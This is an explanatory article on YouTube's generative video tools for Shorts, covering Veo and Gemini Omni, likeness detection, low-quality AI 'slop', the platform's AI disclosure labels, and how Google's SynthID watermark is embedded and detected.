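If someone generates a clip from a colleague's photo and publishes it as a Short, the colleague can file a privacy complaint asking YouTube to remove it, but only if she knows the video exists. PPC Land reports that anyone can file such a complaint.

YouTube's likeness detection is meant to solve this problem by finding YouTube videos in which AI appears to have altered or generated a person's face. The person can then review the matches and request removal. According to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*, YouTube had limited the tool to public figures such as popular creators, politicians and journalists, and extended it to all adults on 16 May 2026.

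YouTube's own wording was narrower. PPC Land quotes the company as saying detection would expand to "all eligible creators over 18", which suggests a person needs a YouTube channel to use it. If so, a colleague who only watches videos would still depend on a friend to tell her about the clip. The same would be true of anyone under 18.

Detection also covered only faces at first, so a clip that puts a person's voice over someone else's face could go undetected. The Next Web expected YouTube to add cloned voices later in 2026. In September, Stout still described this in *Made on YouTube 2026* as a future step, to follow a planned release of detection on mobile. YouTube searches only its own service, so the colleague would have to complain separately to TikTok or Instagram if the clip appeared there.

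Creators have a faster remedy when someone has used AI to remix one of their Shorts. They can turn off visual remixing for that video in YouTube Studio, and YouTube then deletes existing remixes. They don't have to show that a remix breaks any rule.

### What creators find in December 2026

By August 2026, the newer Gemini Omni had replaced Veo for video generation in the Gemini app, according to Google's *Generate videos with Gemini Apps*. Creators open the sidebar, tap "Create video" and can add up to five images and one video, compared with three images for Veo. They can also now choose the aspect ratio, which matters for Shorts because Omni makes landscape clips from text by default and otherwise copies the aspect ratio of the uploaded image or video. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK and some US states can't upload a video for editing.

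Clip length in the Gemini app now depends on the user's plan. The November version of Omni can make 15-second clips, up from 10 seconds in the previous version, but only Ultra subscribers could use it in the app at launch (Oberoi, 2026, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) describes the new version as fast and cost-effective.

People without a subscription have had only temporary offers in the Gemini app. In August, Google let them make up to ten Omni videos for free, and Android Authority reported that it had extended the offer by a week, to 11 August. In October, Google took its more capable chat models away from free users and some from Plus subscribers. *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans* (Mehta, 2026) reported no change to video. Google offers free access to the November model in two other products, Flow and Google Vids,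 although Oberoi could not establish whether free users get all its functions there.

Google made Omni available for free in Shorts and YouTube Create in May. According to Digital Applied, only adults can use it. A creator can tap "Remix" on an eligible Short and change up to 10 seconds of it with a text prompt or up to three photos. PPC Land reported in May that prompts had to be in English and that YouTube had not made the feature available in the EU or the UK. YouTube's help pages still described the Veo tools that month, so creators may find both models in the same app.

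For creators in Paris or Berlin, a paid Gemini plan is still the most direct way to get the feature. Once a clip is ready, a button in the Gemini app's share menu sends it to YouTube.

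## Why Google put video generation into YouTube Shorts

Google charges developers and Gemini subscribers to generate video, but creators can do it free in Shorts. The most likely reason is that YouTube earns advertising money when people watch Shorts, and AI tools let more people make them. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, has given investors much the same explanation. Critics object that free tools also make it easier to fill the feed with junk.

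### From backgrounds to whole videos

The January 2026 release continued a series that began in February 2025, when YouTube added Veo 2 to Dream Screen, which puts an AI-generated background behind the person filming. Veo 2 made the backgrounds more realistic and produced them faster. According to YouTube's *Imagine it, create it*, creators could also generate a separate clip from a text prompt and insert it in any Short. Someone telling a story about a shipwreck, for example, could generate a clip of the sea instead of having to find or film one.

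On 23 July 2025, YouTube added Photo to video, which animates a picture from the user's phone. YouTube's *Unlock next level Shorts with new creation tools* (2025) also announced effects that turn a doodle into an image, or a selfie into a video of the person swimming underwater. These tools still ran on Veo 2. YouTube put them in a new section of the app called AI playground, which offers examples and ready-made prompts. PPC Land reports that Veo 2 came to YouTube with this release, but it had arrived five months earlier.

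YouTube announced Veo 3 Fast on 16 September 2025, and generated clips in Shorts gained sound. YouTube also described experiments it planned for the following months. One would let creators apply a dance from a video to a person in a photo. Another would let them describe an object, such as a giant octopus attacking ships in a harbour, and add it to existing footage.

Ingredients to Video followed in January 2026 and let creators combine a person, an object and a place in one clip. The earlier photo to video feature worked from a single picture. In May, YouTube added Gemini Omni, which can also rework existing video.

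Most recently, on 23 September 2026, YouTube announced an assistant that edits Shorts through a chat. According to gen-ai.news' *YouTube adds AI tools to Creator Studio* (2026), it uses Gemini and should help people who find a conventional editing timeline cumbersome. A second assistant comments on scripts and rough cuts. TechRadar's *YouTube digs deeper into AI* called this "agentic video editing", meaning software that carries out editing tasks for the user. Stout reported that YouTube was also adding AI to thumbnails and testing. Creators can therefore use Google's AI at most stages of making a video, including one filmed entirely with a camera.

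### What Gemini Omni added

In January, YouTube's version of Veo 3.1 built each new clip from text and still pictures, so a creator who disliked one detail had to start again. Gemini Omni also accepts video and voice recordings, according to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026), and users can edit a video by typing what they want changed. When Google added Omni to its office video maker in July, its *Generate higher quality AI video clips* (2026) suggested correcting the colours, redrawing the scene as anime or removing a siren from the soundtrack.

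YouTube put Omni into YouTube Create and into Remix, the tool for making a new Short from someone else's. Omni lets a creator change the footage in the original Short, while an earlier AI tool, Extend, could only add a continuation. PPC Land reports that YouTube suggests prompts for these changes and that the system generates new sound to suit the scene. YouTube (2026) gave the examples of restyling a scene to look like the 1990s and adding yourself beside a favourite creator.

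Each Omni remix links back to the original video. Creators can opt out of visual remixing at any time, but those who don't know about the setting can find altered versions of their videos in the feed. Consent was already contentious because YouTube had acknowledged in August 2025 that it was using AI to modify creators' videos without asking them.

The link also gives the original creator only a modest benefit in return. It may bring new viewers to the original, but a popular remix could equally draw them away, and YouTube's announcement did not mention paying the creator.

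Veo remained in YouTube after Omni arrived. On 14 May 2026, shortly before Omni's launch, Mohan told investors that Gemini and Veo powered many of the tools behind the app's plus button, according to Alphabet's transcript, *Neal Mohan, Chief Executive Officer of YouTube* (2026). YouTube then released Omni in Remix and YouTube Create, but said it was still "coming soon" to AI playground, so people who generated a new clip in Shorts that month were probably still using Veo. Elsewhere, Google has largely moved to Omni, though it still sells Veo 3.1 to developers.

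Omni seems to have attracted more people to video generation. In July, Google's chief executive reported that 40% more people were making videos in the Gemini app each day than before Omni's launch (Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*). But the app's total daily users had tripled in a year. Steady growth at that rate adds about 20% in two months, so roughly half the increase might have happened without Omni. Pichai gave no comparable figure for Shorts.

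### What YouTube gains from free tools

Mohan describes YouTube's business as a flywheel in which creators attract viewers, viewers attract advertisers, and advertising money gives creators a reason to stay. At the investor conference in May, he said AI helped by making creators' work easier and bringing in more creators. He said that inserting yourself into a Short, which might once have taken days of patching footage together, now took less than a minute.

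The Shorts feed can absorb a great many videos. In *From the CEO* (2026), his January letter on YouTube's priorities for the year, Mohan wrote that Shorts averaged 200 billion views a day. YouTube has about two billion daily viewers, so that is around 100 views each. The figure somewhat overstates how much people watch, because since March 2025 YouTube has counted a view whenever a Short starts to play, even if the viewer swipes past it at once.

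Those views have also become more valuable. Alphabet, Google's parent company, does not publish revenue for Shorts alone. But Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, told investors in February on Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) that Shorts earned more per hour of viewing than traditional YouTube videos with advertising in several countries, including the United States. In those countries, YouTube no longer loses money when viewers switch from longer videos to Shorts, so it has one less reason to hold the format back.

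YouTube took in more than $60 billion from advertising and subscriptions in 2025, and Mohan put subscriptions at about a third of the business. Advertising brought in $11.4 billion in the last quarter of 2025. *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (Cobb, 2026) reports advertising revenue of $11.2 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

It is harder to show that AI tools have contributed to this income. YouTube's advertising revenue grew 9% in the last quarter of 2025, just before Ingredients to Video arrived. Growth reached 13% in the second quarter of 2026 and was back at 9% in the third. Many other things affect these figures. Alphabet said, for example, that growth in late 2025 was lower because the same quarter a year earlier had included heavy spending on the US election. At the May conference, the analyst Michael Nathanson asked Mohan why YouTube's growth had slowed over the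 previous 12 months while Google Search's had picked up. Mohan spoke generally about returns for advertisers and did not mention the creation tools.

Usage figures are a clearer sign of demand. On an average day in December 2025, more than a million channels used YouTube's AI creation tools. Mohan did not say how many of them generated video, and the figure predates Ingredients to Video, so it doesn't measure that feature's popularity. For comparison, about three million creators belong to the YouTube Partner Program, which gives them a share of revenue, though many people who use the AI tools are probably not members.

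The computing power to generate all this video probably costs Google little compared with YouTube's revenue. If each of those million channels made one eight-second clip a day, at the 80 cents Google charged developers for a 720p clip from Veo 3.1 Fast in August 2026, the bill would be $800,000 a day, or about $290 million a year. That is roughly 0.5% of YouTube's 2025 revenue. Google presumably spends less per clip than that price, but creators who make ten clips to get one good one would raise the total.

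Google has other reasons to familiarize YouTube users with its models. Someone who enjoys making clips in Shorts may pay for a Gemini plan for more control. Since May 2026, the Pro plan has also included YouTube Premium Lite, which removes advertisements from most videos. Advertisers are potential customers too. Mohan told the conference that they could use AI to generate their Shorts advertisements.

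### How rival services compare

TikTok and Meta, which owns Instagram, have also added video generation to services with large audiences. In May 2025, TikTok introduced AI Alive, which animates a photo for a TikTok Story. Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated clips, in its Meta AI app that September, and let people share the clips to Instagram. In February 2026, Meta tested Vibes as a separate app.

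OpenAI had no established video service to build on. On 30 September 2025, it released Sora, an app in which people generated clips and scrolled through those of others. In March 2026, it announced that it was closing Sora. The closure suggests that YouTube has an advantage in mixing AI clips with the other videos viewers already come for, because its feed doesn't depend on people wanting to watch AI video all day. It doesn't prove that a feed of only AI video can't succeed, since video generation is expensive and OpenAI had other uses for its computers.

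Creators are free to post clips made with Google's tools on competing services, and the YouTube Create app exports videos in vertical, landscape and square formats. YouTube mainly offers them convenience in return for staying. PPC Land attributes YouTube's advantage over specialist video generators to creators being able to make and publish a clip without leaving the app.

### The low-quality video problem

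Critics call the careless AI videos they see spreading through these feeds "slop". MPR News (2025) described a series about an AI-generated kitten that rides a blimp made of pancakes and swims in a pool of gummy bears. One of the videos had more than two million views. Adam Bumas of the newsletter Garbage Day saw no creative or educational purpose in it and said it existed "purely to be engaged with". Jason Koebler, a co-founder of the technology site 404 Media, said AI was "superpowering spam".

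Koebler compared the business to a lottery in which the recommendation algorithm picks the winners. Most videos earn almost nothing, but a few reach millions of people, so creators have a reason to post as often as possible. Filming limits how often they can post, and a free generator removes much of that limit.

The most widely quoted evidence on the scale of the problem comes from Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*. Kapwing sells video-editing software, so it competes with some of YouTube's tools and benefits from press attention to its research. Its staff created a new YouTube account and recorded the first 500 Shorts it was shown. They counted 104 (21%) as AI-generated and 165 (33%) as "brainrot", meaning compulsive, nonsensical and low-quality content. Neither kind appeared in the first 16 videos.

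News reports, including Down's *Going down the tubes* (2025), often treat the 21% as the share of slop. Kapwing calls the 104 videos "AI-generated" when it gives the result, but calls them slop elsewhere. Its definition requires slop to be careless and low in quality, but it doesn't explain how its staff judged this or how they recognised AI. If they counted every AI video, the share of slop was lower than 21%. They could also have missed some convincing AI clips, in which case the share of AI video was higher.

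The two percentages should not be added together either. Kapwing notes that brainrot is often made with AI, so one video can belong to both groups. However, PPC Land described the 104 AI videos as "additional" to the 165 brainrot ones.

The 21% also comes from a single account, which is weak evidence about YouTube as a whole. Even a random sample of 500 videos would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, and these videos were not random, because YouTube chooses each one partly based on what the viewer has just watched. Another account, in another country or used by someone who lingered on different videos, might have seen far more or far less AI video. The test can't show what YouTube recommends to people who have used it for years.

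The date of the study matters for judging Veo 3.1. Kapwing states that its data are correct as of October 2025, Net Influencer gives the same month, and the report describes a channel whose oldest remaining video dates from January 2025. PPC Land's date of 28 November 2024, which it repeated in its report on the January launch, therefore can't be right. Probably only the year is wrong. Kapwing tested the feed after YouTube had introduced Veo 2 and Veo 3 Fast, but before Ingredients to Video. It did not record which tools people had used, so we can't tell from its figures how much of the AI video was made with Google's tools.

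Kapwing also examined the 100 leading channels in each country. According to Down, it found that 278 of the 15,000 channels, just under 2%, contained only AI slop. Those channels had more than 63 billion views and earned an estimated $117 million a year. By comparison, all Shorts together receive 63 billion views in under eight hours, and $117 million is about 0.2% of YouTube's annual revenue. But the survey left out smaller channels and those that mix AI with other videos, which may help explain why AI was so much more common in the test feed.

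The ten highest earners among these channels make an estimated $33.6 million a year between them, The Decoder reports. It cites the journalist Max Read, who says most producers live in middle-income countries such as India, Kenya and Ukraine, where a successful channel can pay better than an ordinary job. The most-viewed channel, Bandar Apna Dost in India, has published more than 500 videos about a realistic monkey in human situations, many of them variations on the same set-up. Kapwing estimated that it earns $4.25 million a year, but based this on an average payment per thousand views and did not know whether the channel received any advertising money.

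Ingredients to Video helps people produce recurring characters like that monkey. PPC Land suggested that the feature might keep standards higher because creators have to supply their own pictures. That may be true of someone who photographs a product or a friend, but a producer can also generate one picture of a monkey and use it in hundreds of clips. Better consistency would make the series look more polished without making it more original.

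### How YouTube answers its critics

Mohan told Wired, in remarks that Kapwing quotes, that a video that is 75% AI-generated is no better or worse than one that is 5% AI-generated. In his view, what matters is whether someone used the technology in a way that was "profoundly original or creative". In his January letter, he compared AI to the synthesizer and Photoshop and wrote that it would remain "a tool for expression, not a replacement".

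This is a reasonable answer to people who object to all AI video. A Short in which a potter animates her own mug with Veo may be better than a dull one shot on camera. The answer is less useful against slop, because the people who make it have little interest in originality. Mohan also told Wired that it was important for a human to have made the video, but someone who publishes 500 near-identical monkey clips also meets that test.

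He is wary of suppressing videos just because they seem strange. In the letter and again in May, he pointed out that watching other people play video games once sounded absurd and is now hugely popular. YouTube would rather rely on its recommendation system, which he said accounts for viewers' long-term satisfaction as well as watch time. He told investors that such techniques would keep AI slop from becoming prevalent on YouTube, but he offered no figures to support this.

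If the system works as Mohan describes, it should work best for people with a long viewing history and worst for newcomers. That would fit Kapwing's result, because YouTube has almost no data on a new account. Kapwing acknowledged that it could not tell whether the algorithm was favouring these videos or people were uploading so many of them.

YouTube's Partner Program does not pay for "inauthentic" content, which covers mass-produced and repetitive videos. YouTube renamed this rule in July 2025, having previously called such content "repetitious". Creators can still earn money from AI video if they add something original.

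If YouTube enforced the rule well, slop would be less profitable. RMIT's *The Repost #08* (2025) blames the problem partly on platforms' payment schemes, and channels that publish the same scene hundreds of times look like clear candidates for exclusion. However, the rule only stops the payments. The videos can stay online, and YouTube can keep recommending them. New channels that haven't yet qualified for the Partner Program have no payments to lose, and some channels have other income. Three Minutes Wisdom, a South Korean channel with about two billion views, had what appeared to be an affiliate link in its profile, which would earn the owner a commission on purchases at an online shop.

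The strongest measure is to remove a channel. The Guardian's *YouTube channels spreading fake, anti-Labour videos viewed 1.2bn times in 2025* (2025) described more than 150 channels spreading false and inflammatory claims about British politics, some with the help of AI. In response, YouTube said it had removed more than 2.1 million channels for breaking its Community Guidelines. That total covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how many channels YouTube removed for AI slop. A video can also be dull and repetitive without breaking those guidelines.

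PPC Land reported that creators complained in late 2025 of wrongful bans by automated systems, including cases in which YouTube closed an original creator's channel but left up one that had copied its videos. Stricter enforcement against slop could therefore hurt some of the creators it is meant to protect.

YouTube's rules only partly address the objection. They can make slop less profitable, and YouTube's recommendation system may keep much of it away from regular viewers, but the company is also making such videos cheaper to produce. It could show the balance more clearly by publishing AI video's share of Shorts views and how that share has changed since January 2026. It already labels clips made with its own tools, so it should be able to count at least those.

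## The AI label that viewers see on YouTube

YouTube adds a notice to tell viewers when a Short was made with its own AI tools. In January 2026, this notice usually appeared in the expanded description, which viewers have to open. Since May 2026, YouTube has put an "AI" label on the picture if the Short looks real. For clips from other tools, including the Gemini app, YouTube relies mainly on creators to say when they have used AI. It also has automatic detection, but creators can often overrule the result.

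### Which videos creators must declare

YouTube announced its disclosure rule in November 2023 in *Our approach to responsible AI innovation*, and added a question about AI to the upload process in March 2024. The rule covers realistic content, which YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content* defines as anything a viewer could "easily mistake for a real person, place, scene, or event". YouTube already required disclosure in March 2024 but left enforcement for later, although PPC Land dates the requirement to May 2025.

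Creators must declare a video if it makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a realistic scene that never happened. YouTube's current help page, *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, adds AI-generated music that is the main focus of a video. YouTube had already listed generated music among its examples, so this was only partly new.

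YouTube's other examples include a tornado moving towards a real city and a match between two real tennis professionals. It also lists a generated clip of a surfer in Maui for a travel promotion, which is closer to what many people would make with Ingredients to Video. The surfer clip may be harmless, but viewers could mistake it for real footage of Maui. A potter who uses Veo to show her mug on a realistic café table has to declare the clip for the same reason.

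Creators don't have to declare clearly unrealistic scenes, such as someone riding a unicorn through a fantasy world. They also don't have to declare beauty filters, colour correction, scripts written with AI or dubbing in a clone of their own voice. YouTube exempts AI upscaling too, although an upscaler can add details that the camera never recorded.

The same subject can require disclosure in one video but not in another. A missile in a fully animated video is exempt, but in its earlier examples YouTube required disclosure for a realistic missile fired at a real city. Some realistic effects are also exempt, such as an AI-generated backdrop that makes a car appear to be moving. YouTube judges minor edits by whether they could mislead viewers about what actually happened.

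The May 2026 update also changed the question creators answer, according to MiniMatters' *YouTube AI Content Labeling Update in May 2026*. The old form covered realistic sounds and pictures made "with AI or other tools", while the new one covers only those made with AI. Someone who fakes a tornado with conventional visual effects therefore apparently no longer has to declare it, even though the video could be just as misleading.

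### The label in January 2026

YouTube's help page *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, as it stood in April before the update, is the best guide to the January system. If a creator declared a realistic AI video, YouTube added the words "altered or synthetic content" under "How this content was made" in the video's expanded description. Viewers had to open the description to see the notice, so someone scrolling through Shorts could easily miss it.

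YouTube could also put a more prominent label on the video player for sensitive topics, which it listed as elections, ongoing conflicts, natural disasters, finance and health. A generated video of a flood was therefore more likely to carry a prominent label than an equally realistic one of a café.

According to the April page, labels appeared only on phones and tablets "for now". YouTube had promised in March 2024 that the labels would soon reach computers and televisions. Either the expansion had stalled or YouTube had not updated the page.

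Creators who used YouTube's own generative tools for a Short didn't have to disclose the use of AI themselves, because the tool did so automatically. This should have applied to clips made with Ingredients to Video in January. YouTube also promised content labels and hidden watermarks for its new AI features when it introduced Veo 3 Fast in September 2025.

It is less clear where viewers saw the label on those clips. Weatherbed (2026) reported in *YouTube is putting AI labels where you’ll actually see them* that YouTube had previously used an "altered or synthetic content" overlay on Shorts and had apparently tested a version of the new label for some time. Weatherbed also called YouTube's labelling inconsistent. Some viewers may therefore have seen a notice on a Veo clip in January, while others would have had to open the description.

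### What changed in May 2026

YouTube announced the new system in late May, and Tubefilter's *YouTube is making AI labels easier to read (and applying them automatically)* (2026) covered it on 27 May. The label now appears over the video on Shorts, and directly below the player and above the description on longer videos.

The label consists of an information symbol and the letters "AI". MiniMatters shows that tapping it opens a panel headed "Made with AI", with an explanation that sounds or visuals "were altered or fully generated". A video of a real street with one AI-generated fire gets the same label as a video of a street that doesn't exist, so viewers can't tell from the label which part may not be genuine.

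PC Gamer's *YouTube says it's making AI-generated content labels more prominent* describes the labels in YouTube's own promotional video as "pretty tiny". A small label on the video is still easier to notice than one in a collapsed description.

A video's topic no longer determines where the label goes. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, the prominent label is for photorealistic content that AI has generated or meaningfully altered. The notice stays in the expanded description for unrealistic, animated or slightly altered videos. For cartoons, YouTube's announcement doesn't support The Next Web's statement that every AI-labelled video would now carry a visible marker.

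YouTube wrote in its announcement that the prominent label "will" appear, but its help page says only that a label in the player "may" appear. The absence of a label is therefore not proof that a video is real.

The other change was automatic detection. Since May, if a creator doesn't say whether they used AI and YouTube's systems detect "significant photorealistic AI use", YouTube adds the label itself. It didn't define "significant" or give an error rate in the announcement. Before May, YouTube could already label some undeclared videos, particularly those that might mislead people, and select disclosure for a creator who mentioned AI in the title or description.

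### Whether YouTube reads Google's watermark

YouTube describes its new detection method only as "internal signals". Several news outlets say the method also checks for SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google adds to AI-generated pictures and sound. If YouTube can read the watermark, it may still recognise a Veo clip that has lost its Content Credentials, the signed record of how someone made the file.

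The Next Web wrote that the detection system would be able to read SynthID, but reported that YouTube had not specified its methods. Weatherbed wrote that YouTube already had automated systems that used the watermark. PPC Land wrote that YouTube's policy made labels based on SynthID permanent. None of the three cited a YouTube statement supporting these claims.

YouTube mentions Content Credentials but not SynthID in the announcement and on its help page. It confirmed in September 2025 that its tools add SynthID watermarks to new clips, but the available statements don't establish that it checks every upload for them. Such a check is plausible because Google owns both YouTube and SynthID.

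### When creators can remove a label

When YouTube's detection system adds an AI label on or below the player, YouTube notifies the creator in YouTube Studio, the site and app for managing a channel. If the label is a mistake, the creator can usually remove it there by answering "No" to the AI question. According to PPC Land, creators can also change their answer for most published videos.

Three kinds of label are permanent:

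- labels on content made with YouTube's own AI tools
- labels based on Content Credentials
- labels that YouTube adds after a manual review.

YouTube describes its permanent labels for Content Credentials in two ways. The announcement limited them to files whose credentials show that AI generated the whole video, while the help page refers more broadly to content "containing C2PA metadata". The narrower version makes more sense, because YouTube also uses these credentials to tell viewers that a video was captured with a camera.

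In April, YouTube's help page said that creators could not remove a label YouTube had added to an undeclared video. Since the May update, they often can. The change helps people whose real footage YouTube has mistaken for AI, but it also helps people who want to deceive viewers. If only the detection system has flagged a fake, its maker can answer "No" and remove the label, at least until someone at YouTube reviews the video.

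If creators "consistently" fail to disclose AI use, YouTube may label their videos manually, remove content or suspend them from the Partner Program. YouTube doesn't say how many failures count as consistent, though a creator who forgets once seems unlikely to lose a channel's income.

Declaring AI use doesn't exempt a video from YouTube's other rules. In 2023, for example, YouTube said it may remove a synthetic video that shows realistic violence to shock viewers, even if the video is labeled.

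YouTube says that an AI label alone doesn't affect whether it recommends a video or lets it earn money. But PPC Land points out that YouTube's recommendation system considers whether people watch or skip a video, so it will show labeled Shorts to fewer people if viewers start skipping them. Creators may therefore still worry that the label will reduce their views.

### One clip made three ways

Suppose the potter wants an eight-second Short of her mug on a café table, with steam rising and people talking in the background. She could make a realistic version in Shorts, make the same version in the Gemini app and upload it, or turn the scene into an obvious cartoon. The table shows what YouTube's rules imply for each option, assuming she makes the cartoon with one of YouTube's own tools.

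| Version | Who triggers the label | Label in January 2026 | Label since May 2026 | Can she remove it now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic clip made in Shorts | YouTube, automatically | "Altered or synthetic content" in the expanded description, possibly also an overlay | "AI" overlay on the video | No |
| Realistic clip made in Gemini and uploaded | The potter, by declaring it; otherwise YouTube, if it recognises the clip as AI | "Altered or synthetic content" in the expanded description, possibly also on the player | "AI" overlay on the video | Not if it comes from Content Credentials or a manual review; otherwise usually yes |
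| Obvious cartoon made with a YouTube tool | YouTube, automatically | "Altered or synthetic content", probably in the expanded description | Notice in the expanded description | No |

The Shorts version is the simplest because the clip is made with YouTube's own tool. The potter doesn't have to answer a question and can't remove the label.

A creator who makes the clip in Gemini has to disclose the use of AI when she uploads it. If she does, YouTube adds the overlay whether or not the file contains any information about its origin. If she skips the question, YouTube may still find valid Content Credentials in the file. In March 2026, YouTube said it would carry over a disclosure from credentials of version 2.1 or later if they showed that AI had made the entire video. Viewers who open the details may then also see an "Info from" line naming the organisation that vouched for the information.

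If the potter combines the Gemini clip with real footage of her workshop, the credentials might not trigger a label, because AI did not make the entire video. YouTube would then depend on her answer or its own detection system.

A false "No" about AI use is harder to deal with. YouTube announced automatic labels for creators who don't say whether they used AI, but didn't explain what happens when a creator has denied it. The help page doesn't limit automatic labels to creators who gave no answer, so YouTube may label the clip anyway. But if YouTube based the label only on internal signals, the creator could remove it by answering "No" again.

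It is also unclear whether YouTube treats a Gemini clip as made with its own AI tools. The announcement makes labels permanent for "YouTube's own AI tools, like Veo". Tubefilter took this to include all of Google's proprietary AI tools, but the Gemini app isn't part of YouTube. It is safer to assume that YouTube reliably recognises clips made in its own apps and needs other evidence for the rest.

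For the cartoon, the potter could choose the claymation style, which YouTube Create offers for text prompts, instead of the photorealistic default. YouTube may still add a notice to the expanded description because its own tool made the clip, even though the scene is clearly unreal.

If she made the cartoon with another company's tool, she wouldn't have to declare it, and viewers might see no notice. YouTube could still add one if it found Content Credentials or detected AI. MiniMatters tells readers they must write their own disclosure in the description of such videos and name the software. YouTube's help page doesn't support this, because it exempts unrealistic content from disclosure.

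Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos* argues that musicians now have an incentive to choose animated or stylised AI visuals, since only photorealistic ones get the prominent label. The music itself may still require disclosure. In October 2026, YouTube also introduced labels for AI-generated music in YouTube Music and its main app (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube labels AI-generated music*).

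The exemption for cartoons is harder to defend when the viewers are young children, who watch a lot of animation. An adult may not need a label to know that a talking clay mug isn't real, but a parent may want to know whether AI generated the video. In April 2026, a YouTube spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was developing dedicated AI labels for YouTube Kids, but gave no date. The campaign group Fairplay wanted YouTube to stop recommending AI content to anyone under 18.

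### When YouTube mistakes handmade videos for AI

Marie Hart and Peter Heacock, a couple in Philadelphia, make stop-motion films about a puppet called Tiny Grandma. They build her from 3D-printed parts, dress her in hand-sewn felt and move her by hand between shots. They told Cartoon Brew, an animation news site, that YouTube had flagged their work as inauthentic and cut off the channel's advertising income. Cartoon Brew attributes the decision to automated systems that misclassified the films as AI-generated.

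Heacock said he was too worried to sleep that night. The next morning, the couple posted a video of themselves with the puppet, and it drew a large audience. YouTube contacted them within two days and restored their income without asking for the usual video proving how they worked. They were lucky that so many people saw their complaint, and a less popular channel might have waited longer.

Something similar happened in August 2026 to Kurzgesagt, a large educational channel known for its animation. *Kurzgesagt accusato erroneamente di creare spazzatura IA da YouTube* (Tagliaferri, 2026) reported that YouTube's system for limiting low-quality AI content had apparently misclassified the channel's videos. According to Tubefilter's *Have you heard?* (2026), the channel discovered the problem after its view counts fluctuated, and YouTube corrected it.

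Neither case involved the "AI" label that viewers see. Tiny Grandma lost advertising income before the May update, and Kurzgesagt's problem was with the system that limits slop. Both channels also make animation, while the prominent label is for photorealistic video. The cases show that YouTube's automated systems can mistake human work for AI, but they don't show how often YouTube mislabels realistic footage.

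A wrong label should be easier to correct than a loss of income, because the creator can usually answer "No". But many people may watch a Short before its creator sees the notification, and some may dismiss real footage as fake. If the label came from a mistaken manual review, the creator can't change it in YouTube Studio, and YouTube's help page on disclosure doesn't describe an appeal.

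## Invisible watermarks and signed metadata in Veo clips

A Veo clip downloaded from YouTube doesn't include the AI label shown on YouTube's page. It does carry Google's SynthID watermark, which usually survives editing and compression but reveals little beyond Google's involvement. The file may also carry Content Credentials, signed metadata that can give a detailed history of the clip. This metadata is easily lost when people share the file.

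### How SynthID marks a picture

Google's most detailed account of SynthID, *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), covers still images. It describes two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. After a model generates a picture, the encoder changes the pixels very slightly to add a pattern. The decoder scores how strongly a picture appears to contain such a pattern, without needing the original picture or the prompt.

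Some other watermarks steer the generation itself, which can leave quality unchanged but ties the watermark to one model. Google adds its pattern afterwards so that the same system works with all its current and future models. The drawback is that the encoder has to alter a finished picture without anyone noticing.

Engineers train the two networks to minimise the following quantity:

E[ ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) ], subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

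x is a picture, f the encoder, g the decoder and τ a random alteration, such as a crop. The loss ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and E is the average over many pictures and alterations. The first penalty is for missing a watermark, and the second is for finding one in an unmarked picture. The condition limits the visible change d to a small amount ε. A larger ε would allow a stronger pattern that the decoder could detect more easily, but people would also be more likely to see it.

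Gowal and colleagues tested how visible watermarks were by showing people generated images with and without one and asking them to look for flaws. They collected 10,000 ratings for each method. SynthID-O, the variant that Google offers to partner companies, added fewer visible flaws than any other method tested. Plain logos and nearly uniform images are harder to mark invisibly because they have little detail to hide a pattern in.

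The encoder can also hide a short message, called the payload. SynthID-O fits 136 bits into a 512 × 512 pixel image, enough for 17 letters of plain text. A company could use these bits to record which model or customer produced the image. Gowal and colleagues don't reveal what Google stores in the payload of a Veo clip.

### Why a detector needs a very low false positive rate

A detector's true positive rate is the share of watermarked files it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of unmarked files it flags. Raising the score required to flag a file lowers both rates, so the detector gives fewer false alarms but misses more watermarks.

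Suppose a platform scans one billion files, of which 10 million contain a watermark, and the detector correctly flags 99.9% of those, or 9.99 million. The table shows how many of the 990 million files without a watermark it would flag by mistake.

| False positive rate | Files flagged by mistake | Share of all flagged files that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 million | 50% |
| 0.1% | 990,000 | 9% |
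| 0.0001% | 990 | 0.01% |

A detector that wrongly flags one unmarked file in a thousand would mislabel almost a million files out of almost a billion, and many of those could be genuine recordings. The problem is realistic because Gowal and colleagues expect platforms, search engines and others to run decoders on most of the content people share on the web.

They also recommend letting the detector abstain. It compares a file's score with the scores of known marked and unmarked examples, and gives no result if the comparison is too uncertain. This keeps both false positives and false negatives low, but some users won't get an answer.

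### How SynthID-O performed on altered images

Gowal and colleagues tested detection on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. They applied 30 kinds of alteration that people can easily make on a phone or computer, including rotations, filters, compression and added text. They ran one test with each alteration at random strengths and another with each at its most severe setting.

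They compared SynthID-O with seven models, including Adobe's TrustMark, Microsoft's InvisMark and Meta's Video Seal. The strongest of the seven overall was Watermark Anything (WAM), also from Meta. They set each model's threshold to give an average false positive rate of 0.1% under the severe alterations. The table shows the share of watermarked images that SynthID-O and WAM detected.

| Alteration | SynthID-O, random strength | SynthID-O, most severe | WAM, random strength | WAM, most severe |
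|---|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 99.98% | 99.72% | 90.62% | 83.37% |
| Colour | 100.00% | 100.00% | 81.29% | 84.00% |
| Noise | 99.98% | 99.96% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Overlaid text or logos | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Image quality | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.38% |
| Rotation, cropping and other spatial changes | 99.98% | 99.97% | 84.34% | 76.04% |
| Several alterations combined | 99.96% | 98.06% | 96.08% | 55.96% |

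SynthID-O did worst on severe combinations of edits, where it missed about one marked image in 52, while WAM missed almost half. Combinations matter for social media because someone may crop a picture, add a caption and post it on a service that compresses it again.
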